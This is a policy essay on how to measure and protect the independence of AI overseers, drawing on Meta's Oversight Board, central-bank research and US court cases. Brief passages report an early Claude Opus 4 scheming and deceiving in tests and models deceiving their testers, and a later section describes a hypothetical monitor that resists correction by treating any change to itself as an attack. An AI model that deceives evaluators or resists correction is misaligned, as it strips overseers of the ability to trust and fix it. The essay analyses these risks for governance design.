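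Voigt and colleagues point out that a court could score very high on their measure if a dictator appointed friends and relatives as judges, because the dictator would have no reason to dismiss them, cut their pay or ignore their rulings. Turnover has the same flaw as a measure. An index of how governors are appointed, like that of Ioannidou and colleagues, helps because appointment happens before governors have had a chance to obey or resist.

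The measure also changes slowly because it covers forty years of events. Voigt and colleagues intended this because they think investors judge a court by its past. A forty-year window would be impractical for AI, since embedded evaluators have existed only for months.

### A scorecard for AI overseers

Five kinds of event would give the best evidence of whether an AI overseer is independent in practice, and outsiders can observe at least some of them. Each needs something to compare it with, because ten adverse findings in 12 assessments is a much higher rate than ten in 500.

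| Event | Compare it with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer publishes an adverse finding | All its assessments, including unpublished ones | It may criticise small things to look tough |
| The developer delays or changes a release after a finding | All adverse findings | The developer may have planned the change anyway |
| The overseer wins a dispute over access, wording or redactions | All such disputes | It may avoid the disputes it expects to lose |
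| The overseer's head or senior staff leave early | The terms they were meant to serve | Some people leave for better jobs |
| The creator cuts funding or access after criticism | Its cuts elsewhere, and its conduct when there was no criticism | The creator may be short of money |

Adding these measures into one score would be a mistake. Suppose one overseer publishes four damaging findings and loses its funding the next year, while another publishes none and keeps its funding. The first was independent, and its creator has shown that it punishes independence. A total that subtracted points for the lost funding could give both overseers the same score.

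The events also measure different things. Adverse findings measure the overseer's willingness to speak, changed releases measure its influence, and cuts measure its safety. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders at most AI developers cannot stop a release. Their courage therefore can't be judged from a record with no blocked releases.

Once people rely on a scorecard, overseers and developers will try to look good on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. An overseer could similarly improve its record in disputes by contesting only details that the developer doesn't mind conceding.

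### What silence means

A record without clashes, like one without overrides, may mean that the overseer is respected, that it is timid, or that the systems it checks are good. The 1992 questionnaire dealt with this ambiguity by giving a central bank full marks if it had clearly won some conflicts with the government, zero if the government had won them all, and half marks in all other cases, including when there were no conflicts. Half marks seem fair when we don't know why a bank had none.

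The problem is worse when an overseer has made few assessments. Suppose 10% of AI systems deserve an adverse finding, and an honest overseer reports every one it should. The chance that it has nothing adverse to report in 20 assessments is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, though this figure depends heavily on the assumed 10%.

| Share of systems that deserve an adverse finding | Chance that an honest overseer reports none in 20 | Clean reports needed before that chance falls below 5% |
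|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 9 |

An outsider might start out thinking that an overseer is equally likely to be honest or too timid to ever report anything bad. After 20 clean reports, the outsider should put the chance that it is honest at about 11% if one in ten systems deserves an adverse finding, but at about 40% if only one in 50 does. Nobody knows the true share for AI models, and that share depends on how serious a problem has to be to count.

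A single adverse finding doesn't prove that an overseer is independent either. If one system in ten deserves an adverse finding, an overseer that suppresses two-thirds of them would still have about a 50% chance of publishing at least one over the course of 20 reports.

Reports will also accumulate slowly. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months. At that pace, assessing one developer would take more than 14 years to produce 29 reports. An evaluator that assessed five developers could produce that many in about three years. But successive versions of a model tend to share flaws, so those 29 reports would contain less information than 29 on unrelated systems.

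Some kinds of evidence build up faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of times someone stopped a system. Such changes should also be more common than stops. If an evaluator got a developer to add a safeguard or repeat a test in half of its assessments, outsiders would see a pattern within a year or two, as long as the developer published the changes or let the evaluator do so.

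Giving two evaluators the same models would also help. If one reports serious problems in four out of ten and the other reports none, either the first is alarmist or the second is timid or careless, and a third evaluator could examine the disputed four. More directly, an outside body could give an evaluator a model with a planted flaw, presented as an ordinary assignment, to see whether the evaluator finds the flaw and reports it when it thinks the stakes are real. The developer would have to cooperate, and evaluators would have to agree beforehand that such tests might happen.

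An overseer with the power to halt a system can rehearse doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and ask developers either to test theirs in front of an independent observer or to admit that they haven't.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over user data and hate speech. The Board reviews decisions to remove or leave up posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. It also makes wider recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may decline. The Board oversees content moderation rather than AI safety, but no other technology company has had an overseer of this kind for so long.

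The members of Meta's Oversight Board have good formal protection. Meta chose many of the first members, as a founding member acknowledges in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, but the Board now recruits its own. Its 21 members serve fixed terms. Under the Board's charter, the trustees who manage its money can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling, and there is no public record of Meta forcing anyone out over a ruling.

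The Board has been willing to overrule Meta. In 2021, its first year of rulings, it overturned the company's decision in 14 of 20 cases. In a more recent case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it ordered Meta to take down a deepfake the company had left up.

A high rate of disagreement with Meta is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the Board chooses its cases. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it issued 65 decisions and received 558,235 appeals that year, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Nearly half of the 65 were summary decisions, which cover cases where Meta reversed itself after the Board pointed out the post. These decisions show that the Board finds mistakes, but not that it prevails when Meta defends its original decision.

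The Appeals Centre Europe is a useful comparison because it is less selective, taking any eligible dispute between users in the European Union and several social media platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. So a body that is free to disagree with a platform may well do so in more than half of its cases, even if it doesn't select the most interesting ones. The comparison isn't fully independent, since the centre started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust.

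Meta has obeyed the Oversight Board's binding rulings, but restoring or deleting one post costs the company almost nothing. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a ruling were expensive. An AI developer ordered to shelve a model worth billions of dollars would face a much harder choice.

### How far Meta followed the recommendations

Recommendations can be a greater burden on Meta, since they may require new software or a change in rules for billions of users. The Board tracks what Meta does about them and asks for proof. Its August 2025 figures cover nearly all of the 317 recommendations it had made since 2021.

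| What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta partly did it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

The annual report summarised this as 74% of recommendations implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already does. The Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says simply that Meta "has implemented 75%". By the August count, published evidence showed that Meta had fully or partly implemented only 34%. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* repeats the 75% figure. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026),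 says that Meta adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part, by the Board's count.

Some of these recommendations did change Meta's products. For example, Meta began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024 after the Board recommended it. The proven share is also rising, with 32 more recommendations fully or partially implemented than in the previous annual report.

The rate at which Meta follows the Board's recommendations measures the Board's influence more than its independence. If Meta had adopted every recommendation, we might suspect the Board of recommending only what Meta already wanted to do. The 72 that Meta declined, omitted or reframed suggest that the Board asks for things the company doesn't want.

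### The money in 2025 and 2026

Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take back money it has already committed, even if it dislikes a ruling. But Meta is still the only contributor, so this protection lasts only until the money runs out.

The Board's funding has become harder to track. The 2024 annual report mentions a contribution of $30 million to fund the Board through 2027, while Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes the 2024 commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years. Both could describe the same arrangement, but the difference matters for measuring any funding cut.

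In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. A year later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. One option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

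On May 28, 2026, the Board announced new funding from Meta to keep it running through 2028. It did not disclose the amount, which MediaPost, citing Reuters, put at $13 million. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* reports that Meta also renewed its promise to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. Meta has not promised funding beyond 2028.

On the scorecard, this counts as a cut in funding and perhaps in access after criticism, but we can't tell whether the criticism caused it. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) says the news came at the end of a year in which Meta dismantled much of its moderation system and handed more of the work to AI and users. Platformer reports that the company also wanted to save money for AI infrastructure. Shortly before the cuts became public, Meta had widened the Board's role.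 In Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) says the Board would, for the first time, review how the company disables accounts, and would advise on expanding Community Notes, which let users add context to posts.

Comparing changes in the Board's budget with changes in the rest of Meta's moderation spending would help show whether a cut was retaliation. If Meta had cut both by 40%, retaliation would be an unlikely explanation. If it had cut the Board's budget by 40% and the rest by only 10%, the Board would have more reason to worry. Meta has not published the figures needed for this comparison.

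The Board does not seem to have softened its criticism of Meta. In March 2026, a week before Platformer's report and with its funding already reduced, it warned of human rights risks in Meta's plans for Community Notes. A week after the new money arrived, it raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts, as Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. In October, the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement on Meta's handling of elections. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Board criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States and against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. We can't learn from public statements what criticism the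 Board dropped, but it made these during and after a dispute over its survival, when a timid overseer would have kept quiet.

Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, concluded that the Board had achieved meaningful independence from Meta and some real reforms, though, as the title indicates, she thought much was still lacking. The record since then supports her conclusion about independence and reforms, but it also shows that Meta can end the arrangement by not paying once the current funding runs out. In its five-year report, the Board concedes that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

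### The record for AI evaluators

No AI evaluator has a record as complete as this, but a scorecard would already have some entries. In May 2025, Anthropic published advice from Apollo Research against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, because it schemed and deceived too often in tests. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. This is close to an ideal entry because the evaluator reported an adverse finding, the company changed the model, and the company published the finding despite the embarrassment. However, Anthropic may have found and fixed the fault without Apollo.

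The monitoring flaws that METR found and Anthropic fixed in 2026 also count. The redactions in METR's later report on Anthropic count as a dispute that METR only partly won, because it could disclose them but not prevent them.

The US government's testing institute opened in November 2023. Its first director left in February 2025, Collin Burns left within a week of being appointed in spring 2026, and another head resigned that July after three months. Three departures in three years is a turnover rate of about 1.0 a year, slightly above Argentina's. Three events are too few to estimate a rate with any confidence, and the first followed a change of president, when many American officials leave anyway. But the rate also understates the instability, because it doesn't count the months when the institute had no permanent head.

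Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is almost impossible to score for independence. Yoshino and Lemos complain that its governing agreement is not public and that it works in "near-total opacity". Outsiders would probably not know if the trustees had changed a company decision about a release, or had tried and failed.

The scorecard's biggest gap is in its comparison column. Nobody publishes a full list of the assessments that evaluators have begun, so outsiders can't tell how many ended without a report. Outsiders also don't know how often a developer refused a request for access or how much a draft changed before publication. A developer doesn't have to announce that it has stopped inviting a critic. Staff changes inside a developer can matter too, but outsiders rarely know how to interpret them, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact shows.

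Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how many important decisions it recorded, how many of those were challenged, changed after a challenge or stopped, and how long the checking took. They argue that a developer could start next week without revealing anything about its models' abilities. The numbers would be useful even before anyone agreed on what a good score was, because a sudden drop in challenges after a change of evaluator would be worth investigating.

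The developer would be counting its own disputes, though, and might leave out embarrassing ones. Evaluators could keep a matching list of each engagement's start and end dates, the requests the developer refused and whether a report followed. If a developer reported two challenges in a year and its evaluators had listed nine, outsiders would know which disagreements to ask about.

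## What independence costs in accountability

An overseer could do well on every one of these measures and still be wrong. It might publish damaging findings, win its disputes and keep its staff, while delaying useful models because of a mistaken theory about what makes AI dangerous. If nobody could dismiss its leaders, cut its budget or overrule it, nobody could correct the mistake. Preventing creators from removing an overseer may therefore also prevent the public from correcting it. For example, patients who went without a new medicine because of the delay could not vote out the people responsible.

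The objection applies most to overseers that don't exist yet. Most AI evaluators can only write reports, which developers and ministers are free to ignore. The bills before Congress would let a regulator block models, and that regulator's mistakes could do a lot of harm.

The loss of accountability also depends on whose control a protection removes. A developer that withdraws an evaluator's access isn't acting for the public, so the public loses little if a law takes away that power. A minister who dismisses a regulator may be acting for voters, even if the minister also has selfish reasons. Accountability therefore conflicts mostly with independence from governments.

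Dismissal is only one part of accountability. Rost uses the scholar Mark Bovens's three-part definition: others can observe what an institution does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on all three. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, faces questions from Congress and can recall products. But a recall punishes the manufacturer, and the public also needs a remedy when the agency itself is wrong.

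### When officials should face re-election

Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) examines when officials should answer to voters. In its model, someone makes two successive decisions, each between a popular and an unpopular option. The popular option is right with probability p. An official knows which option is right, but shares the public's interests with probability s and otherwise has opposing interests.

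The model compares voters who decide for themselves, a "politician" who faces re-election between the two decisions, and a "judge" who keeps the job regardless. Voters get 2p decisions right on average, and a judge gets 2s. A politician who cares most about staying in office panders by picking the popular option first, whatever the facts, then follows their own preference once re-elected, and gets p + s right on average. A politician who cares more about the decision than the job follows their own preference both times. Voters then re-elect only politicians who chose the popular option, and the average number of correct decisions is s[1 + s + 2p(1 − s)].

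With p = 0.6 and s = 0.7, the results are as follows.

| Who decides | Correct decisions, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Voters | 1.20 |
| Judge | 1.40 |
| Politician who cares most about office, when voters learn nothing before the election | 1.30 |
| Politician who cares most about the decision, when voters learn nothing before the election | 1.44 |
| Politician who cares most about office, when voters will probably learn the result in time | 1.70 |

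In the last row, even an official with the wrong aims chooses correctly the first time, for fear of losing office. If keeping the job is worth three times as much to the official as getting their way once, a better than two-in-three chance that voters learn the result is enough to make them choose correctly.

One reason to insulate an AI regulator from elections is that voters will seldom learn quickly whether its decisions were right. If the regulator blocks a model, no one finds out what it would have done, and a dangerous model may do no harm for years. An elected regulator would have an incentive to follow the public mood, blocking models after a frightening incident and approving them after a medical breakthrough.

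The risk of losing office can also give officials less reason to investigate before they decide. Suppose making the choice they would prefer if fully informed is worth 10 to an official, and there is a 40% chance that an investigation would show this to be the unpopular option. Without investigating, the official would choose the popular one. The information is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to a judge whose job is secure. A politician whose next term is worth 5 would lose it by choosing the unpopular option, so the information is worth only 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2. Thorough tests of AI models are expensive, and an official who plans to follow public opinion doesn't need them.

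Other conclusions of the model favour elected officials. Maskin and Tirole would give them the most important decisions, because officials who care about their legacy are less likely to pander on such decisions, and voters can learn from them which officials to replace. They would also give insulated officials less discretion than elected ones. But they prefer insulated officials where a majority is likely to do serious harm to a minority. For AI, the people at risk might include foreigners, who can't vote in the country that releases the AI system.

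The model assumes that officials know the right answer. AI evaluators often don't, so independence also protects their mistakes. The evidence from other regulators is also hard to interpret. Maskin and Tirole cite a study by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that found lower household electricity prices in American states that elect their utility regulators. Those regulators may have served consumers better, or they may have pleased voters by keeping prices too low for companies to maintain the network.

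### Which tasks suit politicians and bureaucrats

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) treats unelected officials as accountable to their professional peers, among whom they want a reputation for talent. Politicians in the model need only do well enough to win re-election. Outsiders see the results but can't tell how much came from ability, effort or luck.

Let A be the variance of ability, meaning how much officials differ in talent, and L the variance of luck. If a reputation and an election victory are equally valuable, the gain from a little more effort is

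A/(A + L) for the bureaucrat, and 1/√(2π(A + L)) for the politician,

where π is the usual 3.14.

| Variance of ability | Variance of luck | Bureaucrat's gain | Politician's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

More luck weakens both incentives, because results are then weaker evidence about the official. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that hard-to-observe results don't, on their own, favour either type. In this example luck weakens the bureaucrat's incentive more, enough to reverse which incentive is stronger, but other values for reputation and office would change that. When officials differ more in ability, the bureaucrat tries harder, because good results are then better evidence of talent. The politician tries less hard, because effort then makes less difference to the chance of winning.

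Luck plays a large part in AI oversight, and nobody yet knows who is good at the job. That uncertainty is a reason to give the job to professionals, but only if their peers can recognise good work. If those peers all share one theory of AI risk, an evaluator can earn their respect by confirming it.

An earlier working paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* adds criteria that divide AI oversight between the two. Bureaucrats do better where time inconsistency is a problem or small, powerful groups have a lot at stake. Politicians do better where the public's future preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or where good policy has to compensate the losers. An expert panel could judge whether a developer's safeguards work, but it has no mandate to decide what to do for people who lose their jobs.

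Politicians don't necessarily delegate the tasks that experts do best. Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians prefer to keep decisions about who gets what, because these help them build coalitions. Fox and Jordan argue in *Delegation and accountability* that handing a decision to an expert can also give a politician plausible deniability with voters. For example, a government might let a nominally independent panel ban a popular chatbot, then blame the panel when voters object.

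### Tucker's tests applied to three tasks

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed conditions for delegating power to an unelected body in *Unelected Power* (2018). Among other things, lawmakers should be able to state a clear objective, the public's preferences should have settled, and the body should not have to make major choices about values.

Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, explains that the objective must be clear enough to monitor because a promise to pursue something vague hardly binds anyone. For example, he contrasts a rule that banks must hold capital worth a stated percentage of their assets with a standard that they must be prudent. The equivalent for AI would be a maximum score on a named test, as opposed to a duty to be "reasonably safe".

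| Task | Clear objective? | Settled preferences? | Free of major value choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a stated test result | Yes | Yes | Almost entirely |
| Judging catastrophic risk | If the law defines a catastrophe | People want to avoid one, but disagree about how much risk to accept | The estimate mostly is, but the acceptable level isn't |
| Deciding whether a model may be released | Not without a legal threshold | No | No |

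Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 3% of a set of hacking tasks. An evaluator can run the same tasks and report whether the figure is right. People who disagree about AI can still agree that the figure should be accurate, so lawmakers can safely give this evaluator strong protection.

Evaluators need more help from lawmakers to judge catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress. Under it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a biological attack, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The bill defines the outcome to avoid, but an evaluator would still have to decide what counts as imminent.

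A numerical risk threshold would be clearer, but the estimates compared against it would be hard to verify. If the law prohibited release above a 1% chance of catastrophe, an evaluator who believed the risk was 0.8% could report 1.2% and block the model. A safe release later wouldn't show that the report was false, since a 1.2% risk usually doesn't end in catastrophe. Even if lawmakers set the threshold, the evaluator still has a lot of hidden discretion.

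The decision to release a model is the hardest to delegate. A model might be expected to save 200 lives through medical research but also have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 100, fewer than the number of lives saved. Some people would accept that risk, while others would refuse any avoidable chance of a disaster on that scale. Experts can estimate the figures, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

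Polls suggest the public wants experts to have a large role. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac survey in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That is good evidence of support for standards, but supporters may still disagree about how strict to make them.

Tucker also separates two kinds of accountability. The unelected body answers to the legislature for how it does its job, and legislators answer to voters for designing and keeping the arrangement. This works only if legislators understand what they have delegated. A member of Congress could probably explain why an evaluator should check a developer's test results, but might struggle to explain a formula for the probability that a model will escape control.

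### Whether accountability makes regulators better

There is little direct evidence on how independence and accountability affect the quality of regulators' decisions. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), by Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty, used outside ratings to study the work of competition authorities in OECD countries. Authorities with more formal independence from politicians had better ratings. Formal accountability to politicians had no clear effect.

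This is mildly encouraging for people who want both independence and accountability. If duties such as reporting to parliament don't noticeably lower quality, lawmakers can add them without giving up much. But competition policy has more settled goals than AI policy, and specialists who rate an authority may care more about its expertise than about whether it does what voters want.

The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* summarises a study that found legal independence a poor predictor of stable prices, and recommends focusing on transparency and accountability instead. But the weak results for independence don't show that accountability would have worked better. Showing that would require comparing more and less accountable central banks.

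### The constitutional argument

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which allowed the president to dismiss the leaders of most federal regulators, the Supreme Court's majority presented dismissal as a democratic safeguard. It argued that if the president can't dismiss an official, voters can't tell whom to blame for the official's decisions and can't remove the official by voting. The majority added that protecting officials from the president often just gives Congress more influence over them, rather than taking them out of politics.

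Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, accepted that responsiveness is valuable but argued that the Constitution also allows for continuity and impartiality, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance these values. Presidents could already influence the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and its priorities had changed from one administration to the next. She also argued that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A law that reserves some seats for the opposition party achieves little if the president can fire the people who hold them.

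The dissent shows that a protected agency can still respond to elections. But some of the control it describes as reassuring could threaten an AI overseer's independence. A president who can shape an agency's budget can use that power to correct a bad policy, but also to reward a reassuring report.

The majority's argument depends on voters being able to express a clear view on AI through elections. A voter who dislikes the president's decision on an AI model may still prefer the president's policies on taxes and immigration. Electing regulators separately, as some states do for electricity, would let voters judge AI policy on its own, but might also produce the pandering that Maskin and Tirole describe.

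Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, doubted that neutral expertise was ever realistic, because policy nearly always involves trading off values. He gave the example of William Humphrey, whose dismissal from the FTC led to the 1935 decision protecting such officials from being fired. Humphrey seems to have got the job through party loyalty, and he had close ties to timber companies hurt by an FTC investigation.

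A for-cause rule leaves some accountability. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Supreme Court said in *Trump v. Cook* that cause for removing a Federal Reserve governor must imply unfitness for the job, not merely a wish for a "more congenial" replacement. The president can therefore seek to remove a corrupt official, but not an honest one whose judgement is consistently poor, for whom the public has to rely on other remedies.

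### Evaluators who think alike

Errors of judgement are harder to notice when all the evaluators make the same ones. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn of an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and developers' staff, many of whom think about AI risk in similar ways. Evaluators could be independent of every developer and still have an outlook that few people outside the field share.

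This affects what they investigate as well as what they conclude. Illinois's audit law and two federal proposals to license evaluators focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues want equal attention to the systems that employers, hospitals and public services use every day. A field made up of specialists in biological weapons and runaway AI might examine those dangers well but overlook a benefits system that wrongly rejects disabled applicants.

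Some of the authors belong to organisations that promote broader evaluation, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Evaluators can also agree without being biased. Doctors agree about smoking because the evidence is strong, and AI evaluators who have all seen models deceive their testers may share a worry for the same reason.

The best remedy is probably to bring in people who would notice different failures. Kalkar and colleagues suggest teams that include accessibility experts, disabled people and specialists in the setting where a system will operate. They also argue that evaluators shouldn't decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. This would give evaluators less freedom to pursue an unfamiliar danger, so they would need a way to report dangers outside their assignment.

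### Immunity from suit

A draft federal law would limit lawsuits, one existing way to correct a careless evaluator. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make federally licensed verification organisations immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

Offering evaluators some immunity makes sense because a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could sue a nonprofit over a damaging report. Even if the developer lost, the legal costs might close the nonprofit, which would make other evaluators more reluctant to publish such reports.

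But evaluators can also be too lenient. Suppose an evaluator carelessly skips half of its planned tests and approves a model that later helps criminals shut down a hospital. If the immunity covers claims by injured patients, they would have to prove that the evaluator acted wilfully, not just carelessly. The licensing body could still withdraw the evaluator's licence, but it might be reluctant to if its own government had pressed for the approval.

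A narrower rule would protect evaluators from developers' lawsuits over honest adverse findings, while letting injured people sue for negligence. A cap on damages, backed by insurance, could keep one mistake from bankrupting a small evaluator. But an evaluator that can be sued only for being too lenient may become too strict. American judges have broad immunity from damages for their rulings, but the losing side can usually appeal. An evaluator with similar immunity would need a similar way for others to challenge its findings.

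### A monitor that resists correction

An AI monitor that its developer cannot secretly weaken would be useful, but it would be dangerous if nobody could change it. It might misclassify a legitimate security repair as sabotage and keep blocking the repair. If it had been trained to treat any attempt to alter it as an attack, it would also treat attempts to fix this error as attacks.

AI researchers use the term *corrigibility* for a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares this with constitutional limits on a government. Someone must have the authority and the technical means to override the system, without needing abilities greater than their own. A public body wouldn't really be in control of a far more capable monitor if it had to win an argument with the monitor before switching it off.

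Rost considers a future superintelligent system with the power to govern, and finds that safeguards which usually fail separately could fail together. People rely partly on understanding what a system does to judge whether its reasons are acceptable, hold it accountable and challenge its decisions, so losing that understanding would weaken all three safeguards at once. Today's monitors have much less power, but the same problem could appear on a smaller scale if only another copy of the monitor could determine whether the monitor was working.

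The protection should therefore come from institutions and not from the model's own resistance. If changing the monitor requires an outside custodian's agreement, the developer can't change it secretly, but the two can still replace a faulty monitor together. The monitor can report that the replacement seems to be a mistake, as long as it doesn't interfere. This gives up protection in the worst case, because nothing inside the monitor would stop a developer that had captured the custodian.

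### Ways to correct an independent overseer

Publishing its reasons is the form of accountability that interferes least with an overseer's decisions. Tucker argues that unelected officials stick to their mandate when they want the respect of the public and their peers, and nobody can judge their work without seeing the reasoning. An AI overseer could publish its evidence, its assumptions and what would have changed its decision. It would lose some secrecy and candour, and officials who expect criticism may choose the decision that is easiest to defend.

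An appeal can change an assessment's result. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, evaluators who had no part in the original assessment would review a disputed technical finding. The common fund for evaluations would pay them, and unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record.

Who can appeal an overseer's decisions affects which errors get corrected. Suppose an overseer raises ten false alarms and misses ten dangers. If only developers can appeal, they might get eight of the false alarms overturned, but nobody would challenge the missed dangers. The overseer would also learn that only strict findings lead to embarrassing reversals. Letting other evaluators or a state attorney general appeal would help correct both kinds of error. However, appeals take time, and a rich developer could use them to exhaust a small overseer.

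Others can audit the overseer too. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skills the way forensic laboratories test theirs, and an auditor could also examine spending and conflicts of interest. But a hostile government could use constant audits to harass the overseer. American law limits this risk for the Federal Reserve by letting the Government Accountability Office audit much of its work but not its decisions on monetary policy. A similar limit for AI would protect the overseer's judgement, but someone other than the auditor would have to correct its bad decisions.

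Fixed terms let the public replace an overseer without proving misconduct. In Maskin and Tirole's model, if an official has a 70% chance of sharing the public's interests and makes both decisions, there is a 30% chance that both are wrong. If two separately chosen officials make one decision each, that chance falls to 9%, though the average number of correct decisions stays at 1.4. A public that particularly fears repeated mistakes should therefore prefer shorter terms. But shorter terms also mean that more officials are still learning the job or already looking for the next one.

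A *sunset clause* does something similar for a whole institution by ending its powers on a set date unless the legislature renews them. It forces legislators to reconsider a mandate that may no longer suit the technology, but it also weakens the commitment, because developers who want the overseer gone need only prevent a vote. If the law instead required a review every five years and let the overseer continue unless a majority voted to end it, opponents would have to win that vote, but a bad overseer would also be harder to remove.

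Finally, elected leaders could be allowed to overrule the overseer but face a penalty for doing so, as in Lohmann's model. The president or legislature might allow the release of a blocked model by publishing the overseer's finding, the reasons for rejecting it and the names of those responsible. The order allowing the release could expire after 90 days, and the government could accept liability for any harm until then. The overseer would keep control of its finding, and voters would know who approved the release.

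The main weakness of this override is that publicity restrains a government only if voters side with the overseer. If a blocked model is popular, the government may gain votes by releasing it, and any harm may not appear until after the next election.
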